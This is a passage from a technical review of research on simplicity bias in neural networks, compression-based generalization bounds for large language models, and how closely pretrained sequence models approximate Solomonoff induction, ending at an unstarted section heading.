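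In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the minimum description length principle to the weights of neural networks. A weight takes fewer bits to describe if the network works just as well with a rough value for it. Stating a number between −8 and 8 to the nearest 1/1,024 takes 14 bits, while stating it to the nearest quarter takes 6. In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber published a method of searching for networks with low Kolmogorov complexity, whose weights a short program could print. The same year, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. Weights in a flat region need little precision and so have a short description, which is a reason to expect the network to generalize.

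This work had little direct effect on how people train large networks. Shaw and colleagues note that methods for compressing networks have not so far led to a penalty that reliably improves generalization. But these methods helped inspire LoRA, a popular way to adapt a trained model efficiently by learning small corrections to its weights. They also let theorists prove guarantees about networks trained without a complexity penalty.

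### The Occam bound

The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose there are *m* independent training examples and the loss on each lies in a range of width Δ. For a single model *h* chosen before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the true average loss *R(h)* exceeds the training loss $\hat{R}(h)$ by *t* or more with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$.

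But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model at once. Let δ be the total probability of failure we are willing to accept, and allot model *h* the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$. If no model's description is the beginning of another's, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting $e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$ equal to the share and solving for *t* shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

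$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + L(h)\ln 2\right)}$$

Suppose a classifier has a million training examples, δ is 1%, and the loss is the error rate, so Δ is 1. If the classifier compresses to 10,000 bits, the square root is about 0.059, so a training error of 3% guarantees a true error below 9%. If the best available description instead lists a million weights at 32 bits each, the square root is about 3.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

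The derivation of the generalization bound does not assume that the world is simple. It works for any description language fixed before the data arrive, even one that gives the shortest descriptions to the most convoluted models. The bound is small only if training ends at a model that fits the data and has a short description in that language. A small bound is therefore evidence that training found such a model, and it implies that the model generalizes, but it does not explain why training found it.

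### Compression bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, put Solomonoff's prior into this inequality, giving each model a probability of at most 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute a model's Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any compressed file of its weights, plus a small overhead, is an upper limit on it. Using this limit instead makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

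Log loss caused a separate problem because it has no maximum, so they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also treated whole documents as the training examples, since neighbouring tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model predicts) are not independent. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so *m* was small and they had to compress the model heavily. To do this, they trained only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed procedure generates the changes to the model's weights.

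For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but it applied to a compressed model that often wrote ungrammatical text and had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out documents. The same network trained normally reached 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

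Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained generalization bounds for models that people used in practice. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows each token to depend on earlier ones, which let them count 1.2 trillion tokens as examples, and they compressed Meta's LLaMA 2 models by rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the text used to calculate the bound, with the next token drawn afresh.

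The 70-billion-parameter model gets a worse bound than the smaller one although it predicts text better. Even after rounding, every weight adds to the model's compressed size, whether or not it stores anything useful, so the larger model's compressed size is about ten times as large. Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of what the weights contain. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models' accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the patterned ones.

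Larger models need not have worse guarantees if the training data grow with them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. In its example of a typical case, rounding to 3 bits per weight gives a bound about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token above the training loss of around 2 nats. The bound tightens with scale because rounding harms larger models less and their losses vary less from token to token.

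### Describing the training run instead of the weights

Describing the training run that produced a network's weights can take fewer bits than listing the weights. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training code. The sender encodes each batch of data using the network's current predictions, and both then train on that batch. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before the network trains on it.

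The total loss during training, minus the total loss the final network would have had on the same data, is an estimate of the information in the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the learning curve and above its final level. If the losses on four successive blocks of a million tokens are 6, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token, and the final network's loss would have been 3 bits per token on every block, the area is 4.5 million bits. This is the same kind of quantity as the regret of a Bayesian mixture.

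Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected area is an upper limit on a description length of the trained weights. In their experiments on two standard sets of small images, the area's correlation with generalization error was above 0.9. A quantity measured during training thus predicts how well a network will do afterwards, though two image sets are limited evidence for language models.

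The weakness of prequential coding is that it must encode the exact training data, including the unpredictable parts from which the network learns nothing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this overhead. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own predictions, and a separate teacher model, trained on real data, selects one. The student trains on that sample, and the process repeats. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so it can generate the same candidates and needs only the number of the selected one. Identifying a sample takes about 3 bits if the teacher gives it eight times the probability that the student does, and almost none if the two models agree.

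The index numbers of the selected samples, the training code and the seed together form a program that outputs the student's weights, so their combined length is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights. For models with 100 million weights, the code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. Qiu and colleagues calculated these lengths without producing the messages, because finding the right candidates would take far too long.

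The most interesting result is that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Counting weights would suggest the opposite. The resulting bounds for language models with billions of weights are the tightest so far, and they improve with scale. The method also predicts overfitting. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description keeps growing, and the bound is best after about one pass through the data.

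Some of the advantage of larger models may come from the extra computation they use to decode the message. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so this doesn't affect it, but it matters if "simple" should also mean requiring little computation. In addition, the code describes the student, which closely imitates the teacher, rather than the teacher itself.

Together these results show that trained networks are much simpler than their size suggests, which makes it hard to argue that large language models only memorize their training data. The results don't explain why gradient descent finds simple functions even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how larger models become more compressible.

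### What random weights compute

The preference for simple explanations might already be there before training starts. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on a problem small enough to examine in full. They used a fully connected network with 10 layers of 40 units each, which takes 7 bits as input and returns a single bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function from inputs to outputs corresponds to a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

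The complexity measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is related to the method behind common file-compression programs and gives low values to repetitive strings. A function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where *K* is its complexity on this measure. Solomonoff's prior has the same form.

The exact rate at which probability falls with complexity matters, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as $2^K$. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, the network is about equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one. If the probability instead fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, each simple function would still be much more likely than each complex one. But the functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20, so a random draw would nearly always be complex.

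Mingard and colleagues deliberately weakened the bias towards simple functions by widening the spread of their network's random weights. This makes complex functions more likely in networks that, like theirs, use the tanh function to compute each unit's output. At eight times the standard spread, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

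They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half perfectly does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, the standard network did much better than the version with the weakened bias. The standard network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other version usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

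This is better evidence than a compression bound because it shows what happens when a network departs from the ideal. Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained network's function was likely to be, by treating the frequencies from the random draws as a Bayesian prior and combining them with the training data. The results of gradient descent closely matched this prediction for several targets and training-set sizes. On two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights again led to worse generalization, although these problems were too large for the full calculation.

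How far this supports Solomonoff's prior depends on the measure of complexity. A Lempel-Ziv measure mostly detects repetition. It rates the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate them, so a bias towards Lempel-Ziv simplicity does not by itself show a bias towards short programs. A network with a fixed number of layers also cannot run programs whose loops have no fixed limit. The 2023 version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, left open whether the connections to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound", and Sterkenburg objects to treating the two biases as the same. The 2025 version adds that much of the recent progress of large models probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

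### An error bound for learning over weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects the two kinds of prior with a more direct mathematical argument. It starts with a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs of a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and stops each one after a set amount of time and memory. Every 1,000-bit string gets the same prior probability, so the prior has no explicit preference for simplicity. Simple programs still get more weight, because a program that needs only 100 of the bits works whatever the other 900 are. There are $2^{900}$ such strings out of $2^{1000}$, so the program gets a total weight of $2^{-100}$.

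The regret bound for mixtures then guarantees that the bounded inductor loses at most 100 bits more than this program does. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that exceed the inductor's time and memory limits.

Bushnaq next replaces programs with weights. Each weight setting *w* in a large box gets the same prior probability, and the learner updates on the data by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all settings. Pick any setting $w^*$ that predicts well. Let *V* be the fraction of the box whose log-probabilities agree with those of $w^*$ to within ε bits on every possible input. The proof for mixtures carries over, with this region in place of a single predictor. Over *N* labels the average gives the data at least $V \cdot 2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them, so

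$$\text{loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{loss of } w^* + \log_2\frac{1}{V} + N\varepsilon$$

If the region fills a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of the box and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than $w^*$ over 100,000 labels, or 0.011 bits per label. The term $\log_2(1/V)$ takes the place of program length. It is small when many weights can vary without affecting the output, so the bound makes the old argument for flat minima more exact.

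The bound holds even if the source of the inputs changes, for example if a classifier of animal photographs sees only outdoor pictures at first and only indoor ones later. But it limits only the total loss, and most of that loss could come just after the change. It also applies only to a learner that keeps updating on the correct answers, so it guarantees nothing about a network whose weights stay fixed once it is in use.

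The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Some weight setting in the box predicts the data well, and the region of settings that behave like it isn't too small. Bushnaq leaves open how large such regions are in real networks.
- The labels are yes-or-no answers generated by a probabilistic program. This mainly keeps the mathematics simple.
- Short programs correspond to large regions of weight space. The bound itself does not need this, but any claim that the learner resembles Solomonoff's does. Bushnaq states it as a conjecture and thinks it is false for arbitrary architectures. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can simulate a time-limited computer if they write out a chain of thought, but Bushnaq has not managed to prove the conjecture even for them. It is hard to keep the unused weights from interfering with the computation.
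- The learner averages over all weight settings by Bayes' rule.

The last assumption leaves the largest gap between the theorem and practice. Gradient descent follows one path through weight space and ends at one setting of the weights. It may usually end in a large region because large regions are easier to run into. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison, by an overlapping group, which found across many datasets and architectures that gradient descent reaches functions with roughly the probabilities Bayes' rule would give them. This makes the assumption plausible for typical problems, but the agreement is approximate and no theorem supports it in general.

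Training certainly fails to find the simple explanation for some problems. Suppose each input has 50 random bits, and the label shows whether the number of 1s in some hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. There are $2^{50}$ possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner needs only a little over 50 examples. Gradient descent can get stuck, because the effect of small changes to the weights reveals almost nothing about which subset is right.

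### A simple solution that gradient descent misses

Shaw and colleagues used a related task to separate the choice of objective from the search for a solution. They wanted a training objective that penalizes description length and can capture any regularity a program could express. They proved that such objectives exist for transformers. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the lowest achievable value of the objective approaches that of the best program, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. To prove this, they constructed weights that make a transformer act as an interpreter, with the program stored in extra input vectors, and chose a code in which all the weights together take about as many bits as the program.

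That construction is no use for training, so they devised a smoother objective that has the same guarantee and works with gradient descent. Like Hinton and van Camp's, it gives a smaller penalty to weights that need little precision. It also reduces the penalty if the weights cluster around a few shared values.

The test task was to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A few lines of code solve it for any length. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers from random weights, with and without the penalty for description length, and another from weights they had constructed by hand with a compiler. All three classified every training example correctly, but their accuracy on sequences of other lengths differed greatly.

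| Starting weights | Objective | Description length of weights | Accuracy on other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | Not reported | 56.4% |
| Random | Log loss plus description length | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Log loss plus description length | 870 bits | 100% |

The objective ranks the solutions correctly, since the one that generalizes has by far the lowest total. But gradient descent, starting from random weights, ended at a description more than 3,000 times as long. The first row is relevant to ordinary training, which has no penalty for length. Solomonoff's predictor would give the short program a large weight, and after a modest amount of data that program would dominate its predictions. The transformer learned a different function that fits the same examples but does little better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training therefore does not simply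 favour the shortest program.

We don't know how often this happens outside such tasks. Parity is notoriously hard for transformers, and the failure may be weak evidence about ordinary text, where many useful regularities can be learned gradually. The 870 bits are also measured with a code that adapts to the solution, so we can't infer from them what share of random weight settings would compute parity.

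Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The hand-made solution uses weights that cluster tightly around several different values. During training from a random start, the clusters merged into one broad group, which needs a much longer description. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for optimization methods that prevent this collapse, or for a different objective with the same guarantee.

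## Do pretrained sequence models predict as Solomonoff induction would?

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its predictions still adapt to the text it receives. Given a list of English words with their French translations, it will translate the next English word. This is called in-context learning, and it looks a little like Solomonoff's predictor, which shifts probability between programs as symbols arrive. It is distinct from simplicity bias, which concerns the weights that training selects rather than what the network then computes from its input. A short argument implies that a perfectly trained network would make the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture.

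### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose we build a training set in two steps. For each sequence, we draw a task τ with probability *w(τ)*, and then draw the sequence *x* from that task. The network sees the sequences but not the tasks. Overall, the sequence *x* turns up with probability $\xi(x)$, the Bayesian mixture of the tasks with weights *w(τ)*. The average log loss of any predictor ρ on these sequences splits into two parts:

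$$\sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)} \;=\; \sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \;+\; \sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on ρ. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ, because ln *u* ≤ *u* − 1. The mixture ξ therefore has the lowest average log loss of any predictor. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues set out this argument in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), building on a 2019 analysis by Pedro Ortega and colleagues.

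Suppose the two predictors from the earlier mixture example, which give a 1 probabilities of 90% and 50%, each generate half the training sequences. Then 70% of the sequences start with a 1, and (0.81 + 0.25)/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 76%, of those continue with another 1. A network that minimizes log loss has to forecast a first 1 with probability 70% and a second 1 after it with probability about 76%, because those are the frequencies in its data. The mixture makes the same forecasts, although neither the two sources nor Bayes' rule is built into the network.

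The argument requires that some setting of the weights makes the network compute the mixture, that training finds that setting, and that the test sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences. The last condition is needed because the training loss does not constrain forecasts for inputs that never occur in training.

Training yields Solomonoff's predictor only if the tasks are programs. *M(x)* is uncomputable, but running a universal machine on random bits produces samples from *M*. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training networks on the outputs of random programs. In practice, the sampler has to cut off programs that run too long, so it draws from an approximation to *M*. The paper shows that this approximation converges to *M* as the limits on program length, running time and output length increase.

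### Sources with a known Bayesian answer

To test whether training gets near the optimum, researchers started with sources for which an algorithm can compute the exact mixture. The simplest is a coin of unknown bias. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a 2020 experiment in which small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, learned to match the exact Bayesian forecasts for coin flips. Their internal states corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that the exact method keeps.

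Genewein and colleagues made the task harder by letting the bias change without notice. Each sequence had 256 binary symbols, divided into segments with different biases. In the main version, a sequence switches bias at its midpoint with probability 1/2. If it does, each half switches at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. The best forecast averages over a vast number of ways to divide the sequence. Veness, White and colleagues had found an efficient algorithm for this in *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012). Within a segment, it forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + ½)/(number of symbols + 1), which is 87.5% if the segment so far is three 1s.

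Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such sequences, each from ten random starts, and compared them with the exact algorithm on 10,000 new sequences. The best run of nearly every kind was close to optimal, though simple recurrent networks did slightly worse. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports a difference of around a hundredth of a nat in total loss over a whole sequence.

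The networks also reproduced the exact algorithm's weaknesses. Partition tree weighting is designed for switches at midpoints and loses accuracy when they follow another pattern. Networks trained on its data lost accuracy in the same cases. This is stronger evidence than a low loss alone that the networks learned to predict as the algorithm does, since a network that had learned some other good method probably would not have failed in the same places.

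Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a similar test with variable-order Markov sources, where the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how far back the dependence goes varies with what those symbols are. For example, after a 1, only that 1 might matter, while after a 0, the symbol before it might matter too. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over such sources. The largest transformer matched the algorithm's loss on 6,000 test sequences, and their forecasts were almost identical in a plotted example. A large LSTM, a type of recurrent network, came close.

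So gradient descent can find a Bayesian mixture when one is small enough to compute. But these sources are far simpler than arbitrary programs. With a Markov source, for example, the forecast depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

For the full experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a programming language with seven instructions. Their sampler ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They trained the networks for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

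The networks can only be compared with an upper limit on Solomonoff's loss here, because no exact answer is available. If the sampler draws a program with probability $2^{-40}$, *M* gives that program's output at least this probability, so the ideal predictor's loss on that output is at most 40 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues removed redundant instructions from each program to tighten the limit. Every network's average loss was below this limit, even though the networks saw only the outputs and the limit is calculated from the program itself. Larger networks did better, and the loss rose with the length of the program, as the theory predicts.

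Solomonoff induction's true loss is below the limit by an unknown amount, because other programs print the same output and some may be shorter. The networks' losses are also below the limit, but we can't tell from this how close they came to the ideal.

Most uniformly random programs print little of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore drew programs from a distribution that favours useful combinations of instructions, which raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that this does not sacrifice universality. Suppose *Q* is any computable distribution over programs that gives every finite string of instructions a positive probability, with the probability shrinking to zero as the string gets longer. Then there is another universal machine *V* for which

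$$\sum_{q\,:\;U(q)\ \text{begins with}\ x} Q(q) \;=\; M_V(x)$$

Favouring some programs therefore has the same effect as changing the universal machine. The regret bounds still hold, with different constants.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses this theorem to justify pretraining on text. It describes a large and varied collection of books, code and mathematics as a heavily biased but approximately universal sample of programs. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires every program to have some chance of appearing, and the review concedes that human writing does not cover the outputs of all computable programs. Whether text comes close enough is an empirical question.

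The networks trained on random programs also had some success on other tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on the Markov sources and on 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and compared them with uniform guessing, which is easy to beat. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic problems, where the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs to the Markov sources.

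A change in length caused a much larger failure. The training sequences had 256 symbols, and on sequences of 1,024 the transformers' forecasts broke down, while the LSTMs' forecasts got worse more gradually. On the Markov sources, where the comparison is exact, context tree weighting works at any length. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers failed because they had never seen the codes that mark positions beyond 256. If so, the failure may be weak evidence about how transformers handle programs. But it shows why the third condition matters, since a network can match the exact mixture throughout its training range and still fail to match it just outside that range.

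*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) found that transformers trained only on the outputs of random computations could predict several unfamiliar datasets without further training, and that they improved with scale. When later trained on real-world data, they also learned faster and generalized better than models without this pretraining. They evidently learned something reusable from random computation, as a universal prior would lead one to expect. We can't tell from these gains whether the models learned a mixture over programs or a smaller collection of useful patterns.

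### Compressing images and sound with a language model

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for internet text, so tests of large language models have to be indirect. One approach is to measure how well a model compresses data unlike its training data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (*Language Modeling Is Compression*, 2023) did this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. They fed it pieces of images and recorded speech as strings of symbols, and used its predictions to compress the data with arithmetic coding.

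*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that Chinchilla compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, a standard image format. Chinchilla compressed speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures replace those in the first version of the study. The model's weights did not change during the test, so it must have picked up regularities in the images and sounds from its input.

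These figures leave out the size of the model. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that it should count because the recipient of a compressed file can't open it without the network that produced the predictions. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the test data came to one gigabyte of each kind, so every standard compressor easily beats it once the weights are included.

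Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues then looked for models small enough to beat standard compressors even when the weights count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers with up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these, and tested them on a gigabyte of data from other sources. The best result on audio was 49% of the original size, against 54% for FLAC. But the small models did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. For instance, a model trained on text and images could not compress audio competitively.

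The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to appear somewhere between 20 million weights and the billions in Chinchilla, though the training data also differed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats the large model's success as a sign that it detects general algorithmic patterns. That may be right, but the model could also be using a simpler pattern. Neighbouring values in images and sound tend to be similar, so a model could gain a good deal of compression by learning from its input that the next number will probably be close to recent ones. PNG and FLAC are also practical formats that have to run fast, so beating them doesn't show that a model comes close to Solomonoff's predictor.

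### Can text-trained models predict random programs?

A more direct test is to give language models the outputs of random programs. In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist did this in a one-week project with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. The models received 10,000 binary sequences from a version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' sampler, written as 0s and 1s separated by commas. The test used only the models' probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to one.

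For comparison, the researcher trained a transformer on the sampler's output, for about a tenth as long as Grau-Moya and colleagues had, and fitted Markov models to 10,000 separate samples. That transformer had the lowest loss, but not by much. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the Markov models, and giving the Markov models more preceding symbols barely helped. So the GPT-2 models, which had trained only on web text, predicted the outputs of random programs quite well.

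However, larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. They predict text better, so they should also have done better here if training on text steadily brought a model closer to Solomonoff's predictor. They were slightly better on long sequences. Perhaps a larger model is more strongly biased towards text-like patterns and needs more symbols to adapt, though the experiment did not test this. The study was also quick, covered only one old family of models, and used mostly short sequences. Models in use in 2026 are far more capable.

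Young and Witbrock hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. In its favour, they cite proofs that suitably built transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and evidence that large random networks already contain smaller networks that do well when trained alone. Against it, they cite the failure on longer sequences and the difficulty transformers have with tasks that need more elaborate forms of memory.

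They therefore also consider a weaker hypothesis, that a transformer acts as a mixture over simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. The GPT-2 result fits either hypothesis. It shows that a network can beat Markov models, which capture only a very limited class of patterns, but finite-state automata can also use patterns outside that class. Separating the hypotheses would require sequences that a short program with growing memory predicts well but a small automaton does not.

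Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim that training provably approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their proof starts from the link between prediction and compression. For any text *x*, they describe a program that contains the model's weights, a compressed copy of *x* and a decoder. This program prints *x*, so it is included in the sum that defines *M(x)*. Summing over only the programs of this kind gives a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$ that can't exceed *M(x)*. As the model's loss on *x* falls, the compressed copy gets shorter and $\overline{M}(x)$ rises towards *M(x)*.

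The argument so far is correct, but it applies to any computable predictor, including a bad one, and it leaves the size of the remaining gap unknown. The weights would also add more than a trillion bits to the program, at 16 bits for each of 70 billion weights. Wan and Mei avoid this added length by building the weights into the universal machine. Any universal machine is allowed, but anyone could do the same for a Markov model. As Sterkenburg points out, almost anything computable can count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor on a suitable machine.

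The second theorem has a similar weakness. Wan and Mei calculate that the forecasts implied by $\overline{M}$ are, after rescaling, approximately the language model's own, as expected given that they built $\overline{M}$ from the model. They also claim that $\overline{M}$ and *M* give similar forecasts, but this more important step relies on the first theorem, which bounds $\overline{M}$ only from above.

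Wan and Mei also use the theory to derive advice on prompting. They recommend worked examples whose correct answers the model gives a low probability. They tested this with ten examples per prompt, on four models and three text-classification tasks. In all 12 comparisons, these examples led to higher accuracy than ones whose correct answers the model already gave a high probability. The gain ranged from 13 percentage points, for a small model detecting spam, to 0.1. But almost any account of learning would predict that surprising examples are more informative, and the comparison did not include randomly chosen examples. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that neither this work nor Young and Witbrock's shows that any deployed model is close to the ideal mixture.

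### The martingale test

There is also evidence that language models depart from Bayesian prediction in a simple case. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property. For data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin, this property requires a Bayesian's forecast to stay the same, on average, when the Bayesian imagines further data sampled from that forecast.

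The two sources from the earlier example show how this works. The mixture gives the first symbol a 70% chance of being a 1. If it is a 1, the forecast for the second symbol rises to about 76%, and if it is a 0, the forecast falls to about 57%. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.757 + 0.3 \times 0.567 = 0.70$$

so the forecast for the second symbol, before anyone has seen the first, is also 70%. Now suppose a model gave 70% at first, 80% after a 1 and 60% after a 0. Its average forecast for the second symbol would be 74%. It would have become more confident of a 1 without receiving any data.

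Violating the martingale property could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the property, its forecast for a patient may depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

The models tested were Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiment, a model saw 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then generated many possible continuations. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models fell outside that range more often when the continuations were 100 flips long. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed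 in the main setting. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test that used written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as they saw more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian rate and also did best on the martingale test with coins. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been further trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of their violations, because the log-loss argument covers only base models.

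*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real models don't reach. Small errors can also build up. A model with a 1% chance at each step of drifting away from the coin-flipping task has about a 63% chance of drifting at some point in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they kept the continuations fairly short and looked for large violations.

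The failures are good evidence that these models did not treat the data as a statistician would, but weaker evidence against a mixture over a much wider class of sources. Solomonoff's predictor does not have the martingale property in general, because its mixture includes sources in which order matters. After a long run of 010101, it gives a probability near 1 to the next two symbols being 0 and then 1. Text on the internet is also full of such patterns, so an ideal mixture over texts might reasonably give some weight to the possibility that a list of flips is not random. Given enough real flips, it should come to treat them as random.

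But if the theory describes only the optimum, as the reply implies, it can explain a particular model's behaviour only if that model is close to the optimum, and nobody has measured how close large language models are to it.

### How much a small error can matter

Even a small distance from the optimum may have large effects. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how large. Suppose a network's total log loss over a sequence is, on average, at most η bits above the mixture's. If the true source has prior weight *w*, the network's total squared error in its probabilities is at most of the order of

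$$\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term is the usual loss from not knowing the source. The second is the loss from the network's imperfection, and it can be very large for rare sources. If η is 0.01 bit and *w* is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, the first term is 20 bits and the second is more than 10,000 bits.

A simple construction shows that such errors are possible. If the opening of a particular sequence has a probability of $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, we can alter the mixture so that, after this opening, it gives each of the sequence's next 10,000 symbols a probability of 1/2. This adds at most one bit of loss per altered forecast, and the opening occurs in only about one case in a million, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bit. On the sequence itself, however, the altered predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 symbols. Li and Teng prove that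 for Solomonoff's mixture the penalty can reach this order, which is $\eta\,2^{K}$ for a source of complexity *K*, on infinitely many computable sources.

Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of order η. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark while still predicting very badly on a rare kind of problem. The theorem shows that a low average loss doesn't rule out such networks, but it doesn't show that gradient descent produces them. Suwandi extends the result to agents, whose own choices can lead them into cases their models have learned badly.

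Li and Teng also consider a mix of tasks that changes after training. If no source is more than *C* times as common in the test as in training, the error is of the order of log *C* + *C*η. Making a rare kind of task more common in the training data lowers *C*, which is a theoretical reason to add synthetic examples of important tasks that rarely appear in text.

### Programs that are too slow to run

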